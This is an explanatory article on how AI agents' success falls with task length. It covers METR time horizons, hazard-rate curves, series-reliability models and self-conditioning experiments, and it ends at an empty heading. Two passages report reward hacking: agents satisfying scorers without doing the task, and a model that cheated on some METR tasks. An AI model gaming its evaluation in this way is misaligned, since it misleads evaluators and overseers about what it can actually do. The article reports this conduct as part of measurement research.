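# Sharp Thresholds and Gradual Decline in the Reliability of Long Tasks

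## Success curves, hazard rates and time horizons

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, until it submits a result or exhausts its budget. Agents complete short tasks more often than long ones. Researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, regardless of how long the agent takes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley) summarizes each model's decline with one number, the time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent's fitted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and its chart of rising horizons is now commonly cited in arguments about the speed of AI progress.

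METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the time horizon measure, suggested that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than completing any single step. Success might fall with task length because errors accumulate at a steady rate, or because a longer task is more likely to contain a step that the agent cannot do at all. The time horizon alone does not distinguish these explanations, because it gives only one point on the success curve.

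Two agents that each complete half of all one-hour tasks have the same 50% time horizon of one hour, but their success rates on shorter and longer tasks can differ greatly. One agent's success curve might have a sharp threshold, where success stays high up to some length and falls to near zero within a narrow range beyond it. This agent completes nearly every task up to 50 minutes long and fails every task above 70 minutes. The other agent might show gradual decline, with no length at which it abruptly stops succeeding. It fails about one 15-minute task in six, but still completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and one in sixteen four-hour tasks. The first agent is much the better choice for half-hour tasks, since the second fails 29% of them, but it is useless for two-hour tasks.

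### Three curves and their hazard rates

The success curve, S(t), is the probability that an agent completes a task of length t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define it as the agent's mean success rate over all tasks of length t in a specified population. The time horizon at level q is the length at which S(t) = q. Because the curve depends on the population of tasks as well as the agent, the same agent can have different horizons on different populations.

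Reliability engineers, who study how long machines run before they fail, describe such a curve by its hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next small stretch given no failure so far. Suppose that an agent gets through the first 30 minutes of its tasks without failing in 80% of cases, and through the first 31 minutes in 79%. Its hazard rate at that point is about 1/80, or 1.25% per minute. In general the hazard rate is λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), where S′ is the slope of the success curve. Adding up the hazard rate from the start of the task to length t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the success curve follows from it:

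S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. It is 0.105 at a success rate of 90%, 0.693 at 50%, and 2.303 at 10%.

Three formulas cover most of what analysts have fitted to AI agents:

- Exponential: S(t) = 2^(−t/h)
- Weibull: S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)
- Log-logistic: S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

In the exponential curve, h is the 50% time horizon and the hazard rate is constant at (ln 2)/h. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the hazard rate is 1.16% per minute. Each additional hour of task length halves the chance of success, so the horizon is also the agent's half-life. The gradual agent above follows this curve exactly, and according to the half-life hypothesis, real AI agents do too.

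The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, κ, to the exponential. Its hazard rate at length t is (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1), where s is the length at which success has fallen to 37%. When κ = 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is exponential. The hazard rate rises with length when κ is above 1 and falls when κ is below 1. Doubling the length multiplies the hazard rate by 16 at κ = 5 and lowers it by about a quarter at κ = 0.6. The 50% horizon is h = s(ln 2)^(1/κ).

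Under the log-logistic curve, the odds of success are even at length h, and each doubling of length divides them by 2^β, which is about 1.7 for β = 0.8. The hazard rate is (β/t)(1 − S(t)). It decreases throughout when β is 1 or less, and rises and then falls when β is larger. On very long tasks the hazard rate is close to β/t, so the curve has a long tail. An agent with a one-hour horizon and β = 0.8 would still complete about 10% of 16-hour tasks, compared with one in 65,536 under the exponential curve.

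Hazard rates are harder to interpret for AI agents than for machines. An engineer can watch the same pump hour after hour, but the one-hour and two-hour points on an agent's success curve come from different tasks, and each run counts only as a pass or a failure at the end. If the fitted hazard falls with task length, the agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, or tasks of equal length may differ in difficulty, so that the long tasks it completes are mostly the easy ones. For this reason, κ stands for the population shape, which analysts fit across many different tasks, and k stands for the within-task shape, the same parameter for the hazard inside a single task, which may have a different value.

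### A measure of sharpness

A simple measure of how sharply success falls is the task length at which an agent succeeds 10% of the time divided by the length at which it succeeds 90% of the time. A ratio near 1 means a sharp threshold. The abrupt agent, which is still reliable on 50-minute tasks but almost always fails on 70-minute ones, has a ratio of at most 1.4.

For the exponential curve, cumulative hazard grows in proportion to length. It has to rise from 0.105 to 2.303 between the two points, so the ratio of the lengths is 2.303/0.105, or about 22. This holds for every exponential curve, whatever its horizon. For a Weibull curve the ratio is 21.85^(1/κ). For a log-logistic curve it is 81^(1/β), since the odds must go from nine to one in favour of success to nine to one against. With the 50% horizon set to one hour throughout, the formulas give the following:

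| Curve | Length at 90% success | Length at 10% success | Ratio | Success on two-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, κ = 5 | 41 min | 1 h 16 min | 1.9 | almost 0% |
| Exponential | 9 min | 3 h 19 min | 22 | 25% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2.6 min | 7 h 24 min | 171 | 35% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 3.8 min | 15 h 35 min | 243 | 36% |

No particular value separates a sharp threshold from gradual decline, but a constant hazard rate clearly produces gradual decline. An agent comes close to the abrupt agent only if its hazard rate rises steeply.

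The ratio is also a safer guide than the look of a graph. Task collections run from seconds to days, so analysts usually put length on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. On a logarithmic axis from one second to 30 hours, an exponential curve with a one-hour horizon appears flat at nearly 100% across more than half the chart, then drops from 90% to 10% within 27% of the width, which looks like a cliff. On an ordinary axis from zero to four hours, the same drop takes up 79% of the width, and success starts falling immediately.

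A linear axis can also make a sharp decline look more gradual. The Weibull curve with κ = 5 falls from 90% to 10% within about 5% of that logarithmic axis, so it looks nearly vertical. On a linear axis from zero to two hours, the same fall takes up 29% of the width and looks moderately steep, about as steep as the exponential looked on the logarithmic chart. A reader who does not check the axis could mistake either curve for the other.

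### Three senses of "ceiling"

When people say that an agent has hit a ceiling, they may mean a sharp threshold in length, as defined above, or a difficulty limit, which is a level of difficulty above which the agent fails a task however often it tries. A ten-minute puzzle can be above an agent's difficulty limit while ten hours of routine conversion work is below it. A difficulty limit need not produce a sharp threshold in length. If the share of tasks above the limit grows slowly with length, the success curve declines gradually, even though the agent either always passes or always fails each individual task.

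Running the same agent on the same task several times is the natural test for a difficulty limit, but a few runs provide only limited evidence. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent run will fail eight runs in a row 43% of the time.

The remaining sense is a reliability ceiling, a maximum success rate below 100% that holds even on very short tasks. An agent that fails one trivial task in 200 has a ceiling of 99.5%. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR observed that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and tried multiplying its success curve by 0.995. METR drew on research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, but did not claim to have considered the figure carefully. Such a ceiling barely changes the 50% horizon, but it rules out a horizon for any success rate above 99.5%, because no task is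 short enough for the agent to reach that rate.

A flawed benchmark can produce the same pattern. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months later, pointed out that if broken or unfair tasks limited the best possible score to 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. He estimated that measuring 99% horizons would require roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled. No existing collection comes close, so the data provide little evidence about the region where a reliability ceiling would matter most.

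### How METR measures a time horizon

METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of its original method, in January 2026. It uses 228 tasks, up from 170, in about 80 families of similar tasks, and none is longer than 30 hours. Of the 228 tasks, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Another 66 are very short software tasks, some of which take only seconds, and the other five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

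A long task in this sense must be a coherent piece of work. METR explains in the FAQ to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them among a thousand workers. Its prototypical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The distinction matters for the shape of the success curve, because a string of unrelated problems would produce an exponential decline by multiplication alone if the agent had to get all of them right and its errors were independent.

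To measure the length of a task, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times and discards the failed attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task typically gets about four human attempts, and METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that lack usable human times. Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR has them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

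Individual human times and expert estimates are both noisy measures of a task's length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Errors this large make any threshold look more gradual than it is. If an agent failed every task longer than 70 minutes, for example, some of its successes would be labeled as two- or three-hour tasks and some of its failures as 30-minute tasks.

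The agent then attempts each task several times, with limits on tokens and time. METR gives eight runs as typical in its March note but describes six in its FAQ. An automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a failure. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task, and rescore runs where they find it.

Finally METR fits a curve to the passes and failures of each agent:

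p(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which can be rewritten as the log-logistic formula 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the fit on many random resamples of families, tasks and runs.

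The fitted h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β), which is about 11 minutes for a one-hour h and a slope of 0.8. Two parameters fix the entire curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. The METR author mentioned above notes that improvement only on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon, because the better results on those tasks flatten the whole curve. METR chose the logistic form partly for its simplicity, and other reasonable curves give somewhat different horizons.

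### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unattended for 12 hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go.

A 50% success rate at the horizon reflects in large part differences between tasks, rather than an even chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range around its horizon on the older task suite. The agent passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had results that varied from run to run on the remaining third.

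The human in the comparison is also someone new to the job. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Some work is worth handing to an agent only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, which is one reason a horizon of a given length does not translate directly into automated research.

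Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's public data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. On their account, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

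### Measured values

Horizons on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite have grown from minutes to about half a day:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
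| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h |

The values for the first five models come from METR's January 2026 release. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from METR's March note, after the correction, and its interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Her colleague David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

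The intervals widen because the suite is running out of tasks that the best models fail. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reported that month that METR put the model at 16 hours or more. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. According to the same page, METR tried in June to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

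The trend over time is more certain than the individual horizon values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked the human timings and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. Lengthening all the tasks by about the same factor raises every horizon by a similar amount in proportion, but barely changes the growth rate or the sharpness ratio.

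On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks help to estimate the shape of the success curve as well as the horizon. An exponential and a log-logistic curve that agree at 50% predict very different success rates for tasks ten times as long. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, those would be 120-hour tasks, and the Time Horizon 1.1 suite has none of that length to test the predictions.

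## Independent errors at every step

A simple possible explanation for the exponential curve is that a task consists of many steps, the agent has the same small chance of getting each one wrong, and a single error ruins the result. Reliability engineers call a system that fails when any one part fails a series system.

If a task has n steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, its chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself n times:

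S = p^n

An agent with p = 0.99 completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks.

To turn this into a curve in task length, suppose that each step takes a skilled human d minutes, so that a task of length t contains t/d steps. Then

S(t) = p^(t/d) = exp(−λt), where λ = −(ln p)/d

The hazard rate λ is the same at every task length, so the curve is exponential. With one-minute steps and p = 0.99, the hazard rate is about 1% per minute and the half-life is 69 minutes.

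### Lusser's law and Drenick's theorem

Engineers encountered this multiplication during the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, Germany's first ten V-1 missiles all exploded on the launch pad or came down too early, although their builders had carefully used high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, who was brought in as a consultant, worked out that when all the components of a system must function, the system's reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities, which engineers now call Lusser's law. Jones (2015) notes in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* that the law may rest on earlier V-1 work by "Eric Pernchka", apparently Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka.

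By 1952 American missile engineers were using the law to work out how reliable their parts had to be. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, started from an abort rate of 5%, which was about what the military tolerated in piloted aircraft. A missile with five major components can achieve that if each fails 1% of the time. If the designer counts 50 smaller components instead, each can fail only 0.1% of the time. The German V-2 rocket had about 30,000 parts, and at least 75% of the rockets fired in combat worked. If the failure of any part had been enough to bring a rocket down, the average part could have failed on only about one flight in 100,000.

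Lusser's law does not by itself imply that a machine's hazard rate is constant over time, because most parts wear out and their hazard rates rise with age. Yet complex machines that have been in service for a long time often fail at a steady rate, and in 1960 Drenick proved a theorem that explains why.

Suppose a machine contains 100 seals that each last exactly 1,000 hours, and it stops whenever one fails. Its operators replace each failed seal at once, and after years of use the seals' ages are randomly spread between zero and 1,000 hours. A given seal then has a t/1000 chance of failing within the next t hours, so the chance that none of them fails is (1 − t/1000)^100, which is very close to exp(−t/10). Both formulas give the machine a 37% chance of running for another ten hours. Its hazard rate is almost constant, even though each seal has as sharp a threshold as a part can have.

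Collins and Huzurbazar, in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, give the conditions under which the time between a machine's breakdowns approaches an exponential distribution as the number of parts grows. The parts must be in series and fail independently, repairs must take negligible time, and the machine must have run long enough to reach a steady state. No part may account for more than a tiny share of all failures. The risk of failure in a brand-new part must also not grow too fast, a condition that all the usual failure distributions satisfy. The machine's failure rate is then the sum of its parts' failure rates. In their simulations, ten parts were enough for an approximately exponential distribution when all the failure times came from the same family of distributions, but more were needed when the families were mixed.

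An AI agent starts each task afresh and has no parts replaced partway through, so it is unlike a machine in a steady state. Collins and Huzurbazar also review a related result that is more relevant to agents. If many independent steps have small chances of failure that add up to Λ, the chance that none of them fails is close to exp(−Λ), even if the steps are quite different from one another. For the success curve to be exponential, Λ only has to grow in proportion to task length, which means that an average minute of a long task must be as risky as an average minute of a short one.

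### Ord's half-life hypothesis

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed the half-life hypothesis in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He took METR's original results on 170 tasks and drew exponential curves over the logistic ones for six agents. The exponential curve fitted some agents better and others worse, and overall it fitted about as well as the logistic. Ord considered the exponential more likely in advance because it is the simplest survival curve and has one free parameter, while the logistic has two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison. Since an exponential curve also looks S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, a rough visual match between the two is only weak evidence for either.

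Ord treats a long task as a series system whose parts are subtasks. He points out that the subtasks need not be equal in length, because under a constant hazard rate an hour of work carries the same risk however it is divided. This also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day cannot extend it to two days by simply carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

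The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The horizon at success rate q is ln q/ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. Ord combined this with the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper to estimate how long each horizon would take to reach a length that the 50% horizon had already reached:

| Success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is one hour | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
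|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 min | 11 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 min | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 1/69 | 52 s | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 5 s | 5.5 years |

Ord rounds the delays to one, two, four and six years. They shrink in proportion if the doubling time is shorter.

Ord could compare only the 80% figure with METR's results. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, and the predicted ratio was 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But since METR's 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, the comparison is mostly between two formulas.

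Human success rates fit the hypothesis much less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant hazard rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but he halved the success rate with each doubling of task length when he should have squared it. The correct prediction is 0.4%, so the discrepancy is far larger than he thought. He suggests that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. Alternatively, the human curve may combine people of different abilities, with the most able accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

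Ord called the results "merely suggestive" and said that the hazard rate was only roughly constant. He did not know whether the pattern would hold on other tasks, since METR's were all automatically scorable, involved no other agents and placed few limits on resources. He also warned that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, which would give the overall curve a longer tail than an exponential even if the hazard rate were constant within each task.

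In February 2026, Ord revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. A Weibull analysis by Hamilton (2026) had found that the fitted hazard falls with length. Ord now regards agents' 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. The exponential curve is still useful as a baseline, because departures from it show which assumptions of the series model have failed.

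### Small improvements and long tasks

In a series system, one failed step fails the whole task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent can complete a task of ln 0.5/ln p steps half the time. When errors are rare, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

| Per-step reliability | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 10% success | Success on a 693-step task |
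|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 7 | 22 | almost 0% |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 229 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 | 2,301 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,931 | 23,025 | 93% |

Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it eliminates nine errors in ten and multiplies the achievable length by ten. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the length, from 34 steps to 69. The same one-point improvement hardly helps an unreliable agent, because one that goes from 50% to 51% still fails about half the time on the first step.

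Success on 693-step tasks rises from 10% to 90% as per-step reliability goes from 99.67% to 99.98%, a change that would be hard to detect by testing single steps. Someone who tests successive models on these tasks could easily get the impression of a sudden breakthrough, even though each agent in the table declines gradually with length. Large gains from one model to the next are therefore not evidence of a sharp threshold in length.

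Dividing the hazard rate by some factor at every task length multiplies every time horizon by that factor only if the hazard rate is constant. In the web version of *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord says this holds whatever the shape of the curve, but on a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, halving the hazard rate at every length multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. A doubled time horizon is therefore evidence that the hazard rate has halved only if the curve is known to be exponential.

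### Do compounding errors doom language models?

An old argument that language models can never be reliable on long tasks uses the same formula. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has some chance ε of introducing an error that the model can't recover from, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

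The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. For any fixed p below 1, the formula gives a finite length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It does not determine p or how much developers can raise it. Completing a million steps half the time would take an error rate of about one in 1.4 million steps, which is very demanding but consistent with the formula. To show that the technology has a fixed limit, a critic would need separate evidence that error rates cannot fall below some level.

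Lusser himself made a similar mistake. After the war he joined Wernher von Braun's rocket programme in Huntsville, and according to Jones he calculated that the Apollo plans for reaching the Moon would fail, announced this, and went back to Germany. Engineers had used conservative failure rates for the components in the calculation, which produced a tiny and incorrect probability of success. The error came from these inputs, since multiplying reliabilities works well when the reliabilities are right.

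The error rates of language models have also fallen over time. If the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had constant hazard rates, METR's central estimates of their horizons would imply that the later model's rate is about 200 times lower. Even the lower end of the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 would imply a rate 90 times lower.

The argument is partly right about any single model. If the model's rate of fatal errors has a floor above zero, it will fail when a task is long enough, and keeping the same reliability on tasks ten times as long requires a tenth as many fatal errors per step. But fatal errors may be much rarer than mistakes. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. Under the argument's assumptions, it makes only one fatal error per 72,000 tokens. Either it almost never writes a wrong token, or most of its wrong tokens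 do no lasting harm.

### When the assumptions fail

The series model assumes that steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and always fatal, and that human minutes are a good substitute for the number of steps. None of these assumptions is exactly true of real tasks. The shape of the success curve depends on how cumulative hazard grows with task length. If it still grows in proportion to length, the curve remains exponential and only the agent's half-life changes. If it grows faster, the curve falls more sharply, and if it grows more slowly, the curve has a longer tail.

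Steps can differ in difficulty without changing the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent gets nine of every ten steps right 99.9% of the time and the other one right 90% of the time. It completes 89% of ten-step tasks and 32% of 100-step tasks, the same as an agent that gets every step right about 98.9% of the time. The shape changes if long tasks contain a different mix of steps from short ones. Hamilton thinks it very likely that two-day tasks are qualitatively different from two-hour ones. If they contain a larger share of hard steps, the hazard rate rises with length. A hard step that occurs exactly once in every task, such as working out what the instructions mean, lowers the whole curve by the same proportion and so creates a reliability ceiling.

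When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the success rate has a longer tail than an exponential curve. An agent with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest would complete 55% of one-hour tasks and 12.5% of eight-hour tasks. An exponential curve with the same success rate at one hour would give less than 1% at eight hours. Nearly all the eight-hour tasks the agent completes would come from the easier half.

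If every error is fatal, the chance of success is the product of the per-step reliabilities even when errors are not independent, as long as each reliability means the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier steps were right. The curve departs from an exponential only if this chance changes along the way. It might fall as the agent has more earlier work to keep track of, which experiments on per-step accuracy can test directly. It might also rise if errors have a common cause. For example, an agent that gets each step of a 100-step task right in 99% of runs completes the task in 37% of runs if errors are independent. If all the errors occur in the same 1% of runs, perhaps because the agent misread a file format at the start, it completes the task in 99% of runs. An agent that gets the early steps right is then probably in one of the error-free runs, so it is less likely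 to fail later.

Many errors are not fatal, because an agent can read an error message and fix the fault. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them, wherever they occur, only 0.1% of its steps contain a fatal error. Its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693, and the curve is still exponential. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors and one that repairs none can both have constant hazard rates, so the shape of the curve is not evidence of how well agents recover from mistakes, though Ord took the good fit of a constant hazard rate as a sign that they are not very good at it. Recovery changes the shape only when the chance of repairing an error depends on how long the task is or how far the agent has got.

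Using human minutes to measure task length may be the weakest of the assumptions. If every task took people twice as long per step, only the scale would change. But Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, which is hard to reconcile with a constant risk of failure per minute. At a constant risk, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute tasks.

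People may also spend longer on each step in long tasks, for example because they have more to read or must wait for programs to run. If a task that takes people twice as long has only 1.5 times as many steps, the number of steps grows as t^0.58, and the success curve is a Weibull curve with κ = 0.58. The measured hazard rate per human minute would then fall with task length, even if the agent were equally reliable on every step.

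## Errors that make later errors more likely

A constant hazard rate means that an agent is as likely to fail late in a task as early in it. If something inside the agent deteriorates as it works, the hazard rate rises and success falls more sharply than an exponential curve, even if the deterioration is slow and steady.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The battery had been running for over 100 hours. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, the cause was a tracking error that grew the longer the battery ran.

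The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second from its last start. It converted the count to seconds by multiplying by one tenth, which has no exact binary form, and its 24-bit registers cut off the digits that did not fit. Each tenth of a second was therefore about 0.000000095 seconds too short. The clock was 0.003 seconds behind after an hour, 0.027 after eight hours and 0.34 after 100 hours. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in 0.34 seconds, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

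According to GAO, Army officials received Israeli data two weeks before the attack that showed some loss of accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. They modified the software, but the new version did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

The clock error grew by the same amount every hour, but the failure had a threshold because the radar searched only a limited window around the missile's predicted position. A small error left the missile off centre in the window, and a large enough one left it outside. Restarting the battery set the clock's count back to zero, so regular restarts would have kept the error small.

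### Slow damage and sudden failure

Engineers describe such systems with a degradation model. Damage accumulates at an average rate μ, with random fluctuations of size σ, and the system fails when the damage first reaches a limit D. After time t the average damage is μt, while the random part typically has size σ√t. If the fluctuations follow Brownian motion (many small, independent random movements), the results are simple:

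- Mean life: D/μ
- Relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean life): σ/√(μD)

Suppose that damage grows by one unit per hour, the limit is 100 units and σ is one unit per square-root hour. The mean life is 100 hours with a standard deviation of ten hours, and 80% of failures happen between about 88 and 113 hours. If the limit is 400 units, the mean life quadruples to 400 hours but the standard deviation only doubles to 20 hours, because fluctuations partly cancel out over a longer period.

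In the sharpness measure used earlier, the length at 10% success divided by the length at 90%, the model gives:

| Relative spread | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.4 |
| 100% | 9 |

The Patriot's clock had almost no noise, so anyone who knew the size of the radar's window could have calculated when the missile battery would stop working. An exponential curve also has a relative spread of 100%, but its ratio is 22. A machine with a constant hazard rate can fail in its first minute, while accumulating damage takes time to reach the limit.

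Damage can also come from discrete mistakes. If mistakes occur at a constant rate and the system fails at the m-th one, the relative spread is 1/√m. A system that fails at its first mistake follows the exponential curve, while one that fails at its 25th has a relative spread of 20% and a ratio of 1.7. A system that tolerates small faults therefore lasts longer but fails more abruptly.

As with difficulty limits, this sharpness can disappear when many different tasks are combined in one success curve.

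Engineers often draw a machine's hazard rate over its life as a bathtub curve. The rate starts high because some units leave the factory with defects, stays low for most of the machine's life, and rises again as parts wear out. The state of a running program can also deteriorate, even though its code does not wear out. Engineers call this software aging. If a program fails to release 10 megabytes of memory per hour on a computer with 1,000 megabytes free, it runs normally for about 100 hours and then crashes. The usual remedy is to restart the program on a schedule.

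A language model's weights stay the same during a task, but its context changes. The context is the text the model reads before each step, including its own earlier output. It gets longer and may accumulate mistakes, so it is the most plausible place for something like aging to occur.

METR's data are poorly suited to testing whether errors make later errors more likely, because they never include the same task at two lengths. METR's repeated runs can help answer the question only under further assumptions. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points instead to controlled experiments that score a task step by step or vary its length.

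### Models that read their own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it is hard only because it is long. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of a set of five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without reasoning first.

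All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having avoided any mistakes. A model with a constant reliability of 99% per turn would have had an 86% chance. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

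The decline could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no wrong answers in the history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on turn 1, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors.

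Unlike smaller models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when given a history free of errors. But they also got worse as the researchers added wrong answers to that history.

Thinking eliminated self-conditioning, at least in the Qwen3 models that the researchers tested. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models approach each turn afresh. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning.

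Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped, but this works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results. Gemma 3 models did better at first, then used up their context sooner and collapsed.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the models all the words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six when it had to answer directly. If GPT-5's hazard rate were constant, it would make about one error in 9,750 steps. The test can't show whether the rate is constant, because it gives only one length per model.

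### When self-conditioning changes the success curve

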